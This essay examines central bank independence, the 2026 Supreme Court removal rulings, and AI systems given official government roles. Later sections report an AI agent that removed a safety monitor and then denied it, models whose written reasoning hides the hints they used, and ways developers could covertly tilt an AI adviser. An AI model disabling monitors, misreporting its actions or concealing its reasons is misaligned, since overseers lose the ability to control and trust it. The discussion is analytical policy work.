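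Long terms make it harder for a leader to fill a central bank with allies. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president fills about two seats in four years, plus any that governors leave early. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't serve again, so they can't win another term by pleasing the governments that appointed them.

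Staggered terms slow a takeover only if officials can finish them, and the vaccine advisers were dismissed before theirs ended. The law therefore lets a president remove a Fed governor only "for cause". In Europe, only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress can't cut its funding the way Hungary's parliament cut funding for its first fiscal council.

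A published target lets outsiders judge whether a central bank is doing its job. If British inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Monetary Policy Committee will do about it. The governor wrote several such letters after inflation began to climb in 2021.

Some countries also let the government override the bank openly. Under Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959, a treasurer who couldn't settle a disagreement with the bank could obtain a formal order setting the bank's policy. The government then had to accept responsibility for the policy and give Parliament its own reasons and the bank's objections. No government ever used the power. A 2023 review recommended abolishing it, but Parliament kept a version in its 2024 reforms. Britain's Treasury can direct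 the Bank of England on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but the order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

These powers fit Lohmann's model fairly well. They allow an override in an emergency but force the government to defend it publicly, including to investors. They also give a government less excuse to use hidden methods, such as threatening the governor. But since neither country has used its power, nobody knows whether a central bank would resist or give in privately to avoid an order.

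### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear link with independence. Many governments were impressed that countries could seemingly have lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

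But a comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the difference. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have insisted on low inflation under any law. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that opposition to inflation from a strong financial sector explained both the independent central banks and the stable prices.

Later studies used more countries and followed them over time, so they could compare a country with itself before and after a reform. Their results conflict. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (2010) covered more than 100 countries and found no general link between independence and inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez's *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) covered 118 developing countries and found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation, particularly in democracies.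 *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, offered a possible explanation, finding that reform did the most good in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. If the limits are very weak, leaders ignore the new law, and if they are strong, policy is probably reasonable already.

Legal independence is also a poor measure of actual independence. Turkey's central bank had been independent by law since 2001, but President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last, Naci Ağbal, had held the job for about four months and had just raised rates. Inflation passed 80 percent in 2022.

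Governments can also get their way by choosing a sympathetic governor. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They rated each new governor's independence from the government using career and connections, press coverage at the time, and a survey answered by 262 academic economists. Central bank laws became much stronger over the period, but governors did not become more independent. When a country gave its bank control over monetary policy, reforms meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments.

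Ioannidou and colleagues think governments may have been using appointments to undo the reforms. The pattern was weaker in countries that were trying to join the EU or had an IMF support program, which fits this explanation because outsiders were watching those governments and they had more to lose from an obviously political appointment.

The governors' independence seems to matter for inflation too. A one-standard-deviation rise in a governor's independence was associated with inflation that was 0.46 percentage points lower. The causation could run the other way, since a government struggling with inflation and debt may be more likely to appoint an ally. But bond prices rose slightly around the announcement of more independent governors, so investors at least expected a difference.

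Independent central banks can still make honest mistakes. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in the United States in June 2022 and 11.1 percent in Britain that October, though both countries had independent central banks. Energy prices and the pandemic caused much of the rise, and both banks were slow to see how long it would last. They had misjudged the economy, which is a different failure from the broken promise in Barro and Gordon's model.

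### The Supreme Court rulings of June 29, 2026

Central bankers in the United States recently nearly lost their legal protection from dismissal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in two cases about officials whom the president may dismiss only for a stated cause.

The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

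In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He doubted that protecting officials from dismissal delivers a "promised land of technocratic governance" and argued that it often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

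According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. Members of the Medicare payment board would probably have lost their protection from removal too.

The second case involved Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038. On August 20, 2025, the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed, to get better mortgage terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign, and on August 25 he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denies the accusation and says Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates. A district court ordered that she keep her job while she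 challenged the dismissal.

The Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only members of both majorities. The government had argued that judges could not review the president's reasons, or that any concern about an official's conduct or fitness was enough. Roberts replied that either rule would turn for-cause protection into at-will employment. He set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Without that threshold, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would vote knowing this.

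The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook met that threshold. She won because Trump had not given her a proper chance to respond. Before a dismissal, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline. A written exchange would be enough. In a footnote, the Court said the president could try again.

### Why the Fed is an exception

Congress had given Slaughter and Cook similar protections, and the Fed regulates banks much as the trade commission regulates other businesses. The majority distinguished the Fed by its history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and let private shareholders choose most of their directors, so the founding generation had accepted a central bank that presidents did not control.

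Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. She asked how history could support both a strict rule and an exception to it. Justice Thomas argued that the early banks had no regulatory powers comparable to the Fed's, and that if the Court preferred an independent Fed, its disagreement was with the Constitution. Barrett and Justice Alito also objected that nobody had asked the Court to decide whether the Fed's protection was constitutional, which the government had accepted.

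The dissenters have a point about consistency, because the temptation that justifies an independent Fed exists elsewhere too, for example when a government decides whether to approve a generous budget before an election. The majority discussed the danger of short-term politics but based its exception on the early banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when they judge other agencies. If so, a new expert body could face the same temptation as the Fed and still get no protection, because Congress set up nothing like it in the 1790s. The Court also warned that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

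### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump soon tried again, as the Court had allowed. In October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered a hearing at the White House on November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House calls it a "committee of inquiry", a phrase that appears in the Court's opinion. Roberts had cited the one President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials as an example of a more formal procedure than the law requires.

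The committee has three members: Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the federal employment discrimination agency; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labor secretary. It will advise whether there is cause to fire Cook. Hassett promised a "completely fair process", after which the president would decide what to do, as Reuters reported in *White House hearing on Fed's Cook delayed to December, Hassett says* (2026). On November 6, both sides' lawyers asked the judge to put Cook's lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

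The White House moved the hearing to December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). In a letter released on November 17, Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said she would not take part. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes him as calling the committee a façade for a "predetermined decision". Officials have said the hearing may go ahead without her and the committee may hold her absence against her.

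Lowell's suspicion is reasonable, since the committee's members owe their jobs to Trump, who has already tried to fire Cook. But the Court required only a chance to respond, not a neutral panel. If Trump dismisses her again, the harder question will be whether an alleged false statement on a private mortgage makes someone unfit to set interest rates. The judges will also have to consider whether the accusation is a pretext for appointing someone more willing to cut rates.

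Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that the ruling only partly protects the Fed, because presidents can still threaten its officials and make demands of them. Cook has spent more than a year defending her job, and other governors can see what they might face in a dispute with the president.

So far, though, the Fed has not given Trump the rate cuts he wants. In June 2026, its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against the cut he was demanding, even though he had chosen its chair, Kevin Warsh (Kuttner 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*). A single decision is limited evidence, but it shows that appointing the chair doesn't guarantee control of the committee. The chair has one of the twelve votes, and five others belong to the presidents of regional Fed banks, whom the White House does not appoint.

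### When delegation is defensible

The inflation-bias model explains why a government might want to bind itself, but not when it is fair to remove a decision from voters' control. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for doing so in *Unelected Power* (2018). The table lists the main ones and how well interest-rate setting meets them.

| Condition | Interest rates |
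|---|---|
| Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it | Yes, as an inflation target |
| The public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable | Mostly, since few voters want high inflation |
| Elected leaders can't credibly commit themselves to the goal | Yes, if the inflation-bias argument is right |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge how officials use them | Yes for interest rates, less clearly for large bond purchases |
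| Officials don't make major choices about values or who gets what | Disputed |

Tucker also wants a legislature able to supervise the agency, and a society that gives the agency's officials enough prestige for them to care about doing the job well. Prestige matters because officials who are hard to dismiss need another reason to stick to the goal.

Alesina and Tabellini model bureaucrats as wanting other professionals to think them competent, and politicians as wanting enough votes to win. Concern for professional reputation works well when experts can tell good work from bad. Politicians do better when a policy creates losers whom the government ought to compensate, because they control taxes and spending and need the losers' votes.

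Alesina and Tabellini add that politicians won't necessarily delegate the right tasks. A leader may hand over a risky decision to avoid blame for it, and keep one that can be used to grant favors, even if an independent agency would handle it better. This may be part of why governments have given up control of interest rates far more readily than control of tax breaks.

### Who gains and loses from interest rates

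Tucker's condition about distribution is the hardest for central banks to meet. In *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998), the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that decisions about inflation and unemployment are political because the two hurt different groups. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and they put some people out of work. When the Fed brought down inflation in the early 1980s, American unemployment rose to 10.8 percent. *Innocent Bystanders?* (2017), by Olivier Coibion and colleagues, found that unexpected rate increases in the United States widened inequality in incomes and consumption.

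Low interest rates also benefit some households more than others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England bought hundreds of billions of pounds of bonds to hold down long-term interest rates. This raised the prices of shares and other assets. The richest 5 percent of households owned about 40 percent of these assets, according to the Bank's 2012 analysis. The purchases also supported jobs, so poorer households gained too, but less in pounds than richer ones.

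Defenders of independence reply that returning the decision to politicians would not remove these effects. Surprise inflation redistributes money too. If prices rise 5 percent more than a bank expected when it made a £200,000 fixed-rate loan, the borrower gains about £10,000 in real terms at the lender's expense. Governments are usually the largest borrowers. Defenders also point out that elected leaders keep control of taxes and benefits, which they can use to help people who lose from a change in interest rates.

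Both replies are sound, but they don't fully answer Stiglitz's objection. Rogoff's banker, by design, does less about a recession than the public would want, and the people who lose their jobs suffer most. Even with a fixed target, a central bank must decide how quickly to bring inflation back to it. Moving faster raises unemployment now, while moving slower prolongs the inflation. Economists can estimate both effects, but they have no special knowledge of how to weigh a worker's job against a pensioner's savings.

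Elected leaders could make more of that choice themselves by telling the bank how much weight to give jobs and how quickly to return inflation to its target. Britain does this in part. The chancellor, an elected minister, gives the Bank of England written instructions that allow inflation to stay off target for a time if correcting it quickly would make output too unstable. The chancellor also had to authorize the Bank's bond purchases in 2009, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The purchases began to lose money when interest rates rose in 2022, and taxpayers have since paid the Bank tens of billions of pounds under that agreement.

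## AI systems in official roles and the legal weight their advice could carry

A few governments have now given AI systems official positions. These systems have no careers to protect, whereas a central banker who makes a bad decision faces questions from legislators and may lose a reputation built over a career. There is little public evidence that the three best-known examples, in the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania, have changed any decision.

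In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Emirati prime minister, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analyze their decisions immediately and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. He did not say that ministers would have to request its advice or respond to it, so the advice seems to have less legal force than that of Britain's drugs council. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes the cabinet's secretary-general as saying that AI may inform decisions but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system as a member of these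 boards but gives no example of its advice.

### A vote in Kazakhstan and a minister in Albania

Kazakhstan gave an AI system a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that controls the country's national companies, has $96 billion in assets, and the prime minister chairs its board. In September 2025 the government, the fund's only shareholder, added a system called SKAI to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI uses a Kazakh language model to analyze regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the companies the fund oversees. It can vote on strategy, finance and governance, according to Marabai, in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

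The known uses of SKAI are modest, and an ordinary staff report could have provided what it supplied at its first board meeting. The system gave figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would exceed the annual plan (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025)). Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* lists six board meetings that SKAI took part in but does not mention how it voted. An analyst quoted by Fergana News pointed out that people write the system's prompts and that outsiders will never see them.

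SKAI's seat on Samruk-Kazyna's board may not be lawful. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) explains that Kazakh company law allows only a "natural person" to be a director. The fund answered that a special law lets the government elect the board's members, but Ospanov replies that this law covers who chooses the directors, not who can be one. Somebody would also have to sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, although directors may not delegate their work. He advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision. A lawsuit seems unlikely because only a director or a shareholder can challenge the board's decisions, and the sole shareholder appointed SKAI. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human.

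Two months after SKAI joined the board, Kazakhstan passed *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law that sorts AI systems by how much control people keep. A system has low autonomy if it makes recommendations and a person always makes the final choice, medium autonomy if it decides but a person can correct or cancel the decision, and high autonomy if nobody can. These grades correspond roughly to advice that a leader may ignore, advice with default force and advice with binding force. SKAI's board vote fits none of these grades well, since SKAI makes its own choice but the seven human members can outvote it. The law also requires owners and users to keep continuous control of their systems. A member of parliament quoted in Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* said that AI is not a legal subject, so responsibility stays with the people who use it.

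On December 1, 2026, the government appointed a new head of Samruk Kazyna, and President Tokayev criticized the fund's bureaucracy, procurement and ineffective boards of directors, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). SKAI, with one vote out of eight, could hardly have caused these problems, but after fourteen months there was no sign that it had reduced them.

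Albania's AI system Diella has the title of minister but perhaps less power than the title suggests. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for it.

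A year later, Albanian ministers still described using AI in procurement as a plan. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to start the following autumn. In October 2026 she said it would begin that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from November, describes Diella presenting a new procurement model in a video. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 ore, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Investigators are examining the agency that built Diella for alleged bid-rigging (ABC Color, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, 2026).

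### Robodebt

An automated system can have legal force without an official title. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government expanded nationally in 2016, used simple arithmetic to claim money back from welfare recipients. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and asked them to explain any mismatch. When someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system often divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

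Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Her income averaged over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much in each of the 13 fortnights when she in fact earned nothing. She reported her income truthfully, but the system calculates that the government overpaid her.

The calculation had default force because the debt stood unless she disproved it, whereas a government ordinarily has to prove a debt it claims. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not satisfy the law, and a tribunal began rejecting such debts in 2017. The government did not appeal, so no court ruled on the method until 2019, when the government conceded a case. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in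 2023.

Many people paid because they could not find the evidence or assumed the government was right, so a low number of successful challenges would have been weak evidence that the debts were accurate. The comparison with a minister who receives AI advice isn't exact, because a minister has lawyers and staff, but a right to override a system is of little use to anyone who lacks the time or information to exercise it.

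### European rules on human oversight

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law with suitable safeguards authorizes. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

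An automated system's output can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if it is called advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bennett v. Spear*, when it considered a biological opinion's effect on the agency that received it rather than just its advisory form.

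Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets welfare benefits, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

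Neither article directly addresses an AI system that advises a cabinet. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, whereas closing every school is a general measure. National policy advice isn't clearly on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. Article 14 requires that somebody be able to override the output, but it does not limit how difficult an override may be. A law that put AI advice into effect after ten days unless the legislature objected might well comply.

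### The case for giving AI advice some force

One argument for such a law is that events may soon move faster than governments can. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that if current trends last until AI matches that effort, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if his colleagues had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

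If a legislature needs two months to debate a danger that grows in two weeks, its delay amounts to a decision to do nothing. Advice with default force would take effect during the delay unless the legislature rejected it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't establish that AI advice should have this force. They think AI advisers could help significantly, but that good decisions would still depend on the speed of human brains and institutional schedules. They also argue that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems. A default rule is also less safe when events move quickly, because legislators have less time to discover that the advice is wrong and reject it.

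The other argument is that leaders would ignore sound advice, however good the system became. Closing schools before an epidemic angers parents immediately, while the people it saves never learn that they were in danger. The more accurate the advice, the more harm leaders would do by ignoring it. However, a leader might also reject the advice because nobody has shown that the system deserves trust. In that case, legal force would replace evidence that the developer ought to supply.

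### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for safeguards in the law that governs agencies. Legislators and judges already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI, but the same problem arises when AI advises on epidemics or taxes.

Caputo first recommends delegating only for specific and limited purposes, as Congress must when it gives power to an agency. Caputo suggests that people should design the most critical rules, such as those on military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely direct any AI system that designs them. For a less critical rule, such as one on when a company must test its models for danger, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person could accept or reject.

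Procedure can also make up for a supervisor's lack of knowledge, as it does when judges review an agency's reasons. Caputo would require AI systems to follow established procedures and give reasons for their decisions. The systems would also have to consider and answer public comments, as agencies do when they write rules. An AI system could read a million comments, which agency staff can't, but lobbyists could use AI to write comments.

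Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the comparison has a weak point. Procedures restrain an agency partly because its officials fear losing their jobs or standing. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies rely on people who respond to penalties. Adding AI can create what they call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears because each person can blame the system. They regard this as an avoidable design mistake. A government should keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure that users can verify that a system works, and not use AI where it would damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or long-term stability.

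The second condition may be the hardest to meet. If an AI adviser is valuable because it notices things that experts miss, the experts may not be able to check its advice quickly.

### An epidemic warning under four rules

Suppose an AI system that tracks hospital admissions, laboratory results and wastewater warns that a dangerous new virus is spreading. It recommends closing schools and banning large gatherings for four weeks. Without action, infections double every week.

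| Legal form | If the warning is right | If the warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The health minister must ask for the assessment but can quietly do nothing | The minister can ignore it at no cost |
| Published reasons within 14 days | A refusal becomes public and experts can attack it, but infections may have quadrupled by then | Experts may find the error once the minister publishes, but a nervous minister may already have closed the schools |
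| Automatic effect unless the legislature objects within 10 days | The measures start after ten days even if the minister hesitates, when infections have risen about 2.7-fold | The legislature can stop the measures, but if it misses the error the country pays for needless closures |
| Full delegation | The measures start at once | Schools close at once, and elected leaders can reopen them only by changing the law |

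A duty to consult works well when the minister is competent, but it does almost nothing to restrain one who is tempted to ignore the advice. Requiring ministers to publish their reasons puts more pressure on a tempted minister, but it could also make a competent one too cautious, because a minister who rejects a true warning will be remembered for the resulting deaths, while one who follows a false alarm can blame the system.

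Legislators face the same incentive, so they may rarely object even when they have doubts. They may also run out of time. Members of Parliament had 40 days to annul the regulations on NICE's threshold, and that period ended without a vote. In practice, automatic effect after ten days could be close to full delegation with a delay.

Some invented numbers show what the choice between those two depends on. Say the measures cost $6 billion. They prevent $30 billion of harm if they start at once and $20 billion if they start after ten days. Say also that the legislature stops half of the false warnings and none of the true ones. If p is the share of warnings that are right, the average gain per warning, in billions of dollars, is

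30p − 6 under full delegation, and

14p − 3(1 − p) = 17p − 3 under automatic effect.

If half the warnings are right, full delegation gains $9 billion per warning and automatic effect gains $5.5 billion. If only one in ten is right, full delegation loses $3 billion and automatic effect loses $1.3 billion.

Even a very good system might be right less often than it seems. Suppose it makes an assessment every week for ten years and catches the only real epidemic in that time. If it gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other weeks, it produces about five false alarms, and only 16 percent of its warnings are right. Both rules then lose money, and full delegation loses more. If the false alarm rate is 0.5 percent, about 28 percent of the warnings are right, and both rules gain money, with full delegation gaining more.

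A government could not easily tell which of these two systems it had. A two-year trial would produce, on average, about one false alarm at the higher rate and half of one at the lower rate, far too few to distinguish the systems. The government could test the system on past epidemics, but a language model's training data may have included accounts of them. Smaller outbreaks would provide more cases, though a system that predicts seasonal flu well might still misjudge a new virus. The case for full delegation therefore depends on an error rate that is very hard to measure for rare disasters and easier to measure for frequent decisions such as hospital staffing.

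### Whether an AI system's reasons can count

American agencies must defend a decision with the reasons they gave when they made it, and Caputo stresses that these should be the true reasons. A language model can easily write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent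 of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better, but a government would need evidence about the particular system it relied on.

Officials also give false reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. He said the question would help enforce voting rights, but internal records showed he had wanted it before anyone raised that purpose. Courts could examine an AI system's records in a similar way and could also order tests that are impossible with a person. If the epidemic system cites rising virus levels in wastewater as the reason for a warning, engineers can run it again without the wastewater data. If the warning doesn't change, the wastewater probably wasn't the reason for it. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying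 its internal workings could eventually show more about its motives than anyone can learn about an agency's.

An AI system's explanation can help people judge its advice even if it misdescribes how the system reached that advice. If the system cites wastewater figures in a warning, epidemiologists can check them and decide whether they justify closing schools, whatever produced the warning. But the explanation offers little protection against a hidden influence, such as faulty data or an instruction from the model developer, because it could be just as convincing with or without that influence.

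AI also makes it easy to write justifications for a decision. Hard-look review constrains agencies partly because a bad decision is difficult to defend when the full evidence is on record. A capable model could write equally thorough defenses of closing the schools and of keeping them open, and a judge might find both adequate.

The government could instead require a named official to check the warning, sign a statement of reasons and defend it in court, with the system's output and test results in the record. The process would again include someone who can be questioned and dismissed. But the official would need time and expertise to disagree with the system, and would have little time if an epidemic were doubling every week.

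## Who would gain power if AI advice took effect by default

If a law put AI advice into effect automatically, it would give power to anyone who could steer the system, which could include the model developer, a disloyal employee, a contractor who installs the system or a government that can cut off access to it. An official who signs an AI system's warning has to defend it in public, but the company that trained the system can change later warnings without signing them.

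People can steer an AI adviser at five main points, and each has a rough counterpart among human experts.

| Point of control | Who holds it | Human counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model developer | Choosing a panel's members | One choice shapes every piece of advice |
| Written specification of behavior | The model developer | Writing the panel's terms of reference | A company writes it instead of a legislature |
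| Hidden instructions | The developer or whoever installs the system | A private call to a member before a vote | No panel member is there to leak the call |
| Updates | The model developer | Replacing members | The adviser keeps its name and legal role |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer or a government | Dismissing the panel | The advice can stop everywhere at once |

Human experts are harder to steer quietly than AI models, because nobody can interview a model after its developer replaces it. When the British government dismissed David Nutt from the drugs council, five of his colleagues publicly resigned.

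Two incidents in 2025 show how easily a model's behavior can change. In April, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had not intended the change, and most of its tests before the release had looked good. In May, the chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission, and it started to publish those instructions. Users noticed both changes because they were crude. Advice on mining permits that leaned slightly toward one company would have been much harder to notice.

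### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and issued a new version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains how the company divides control over the models. OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to stay within the Spec's limits. Businesses that build products on the models give instructions within those limits, and users can direct the models only within the limits set by both OpenAI and those businesses.

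A government that used an OpenAI model as its adviser would be a customer under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults, which customers can change, from hard rules, which they can't. Most of the hard rules forbid things like helping to cause a catastrophe or breaking the law, so a government would seldom want to remove one. But if a statute required the adviser to do something that a hard rule forbids, OpenAI's rule would rank above the government's instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

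OpenAI's staff decide what the Spec contains. Any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company also invites public comments but doesn't need anyone else's consent. In October it moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the top level to a level where users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, although an AI model he consulted predicted it would make little practical difference. An American agency that rewrote a binding rule would normally have to publish a proposal and answer comments first.

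OpenAI recognizes the problem and says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The new Spec warns against a model that privately decides what people really want or what a future society should choose. It also tells the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. If models followed these rules reliably, an AI adviser would not resist a leader who overrode it.

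However, a specification states only how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Training can teach behavior that nobody intended, and it can't cover every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. As models rely more on judgment, legislators can learn less about their advice from reading the rules.

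The Spec also allows hidden instructions from people outside OpenAI. The company pledges never to use such instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But businesses that build on its models may explicitly instruct a model to take a particular perspective. A contractor or a ministry could give a government's AI adviser the same kind of instruction, and legislators who saw only the advice would not know about it.

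### Tilts too small to override

Suppose, in the override-cost model, that each override has a cost of 3 and somebody tilts the advice so that each piece harms the leader by 2. Even a leader who notices the tilt lets every piece stand, because overriding it would mean losing 3 to avoid losing 2. Over 500 decisions, the harm adds up to 1,000. The leader would do much better to replace the adviser at a one-time cost of 100, but would know this only after seeing the whole pattern.

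Favoritism in an AI system's choices may be almost invisible. A system that ought to pick each of two equally good suppliers half the time might, after an update, pick the developer's business partner 52 percent of the time. In 400 contracts the partner can expect to win 208 instead of 200, but luck alone often moves the total by 10 or more, so an auditor who read the records would have no good reason to suspect anything.

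A nine-member panel is harder to sway than a single AI model because an outsider has to influence at least five members. If each member independently has a 20 percent chance of being under an outsider's influence, the chance that at least five of them are is about 2 percent. A single model with the same 20 percent chance is ten times as likely to be under that influence, and using nine copies of it would not reduce the risk. But the panel's advantage depends on its members' independence, and a health secretary who can replace a whole vaccine committee doesn't have to influence its members one by one.

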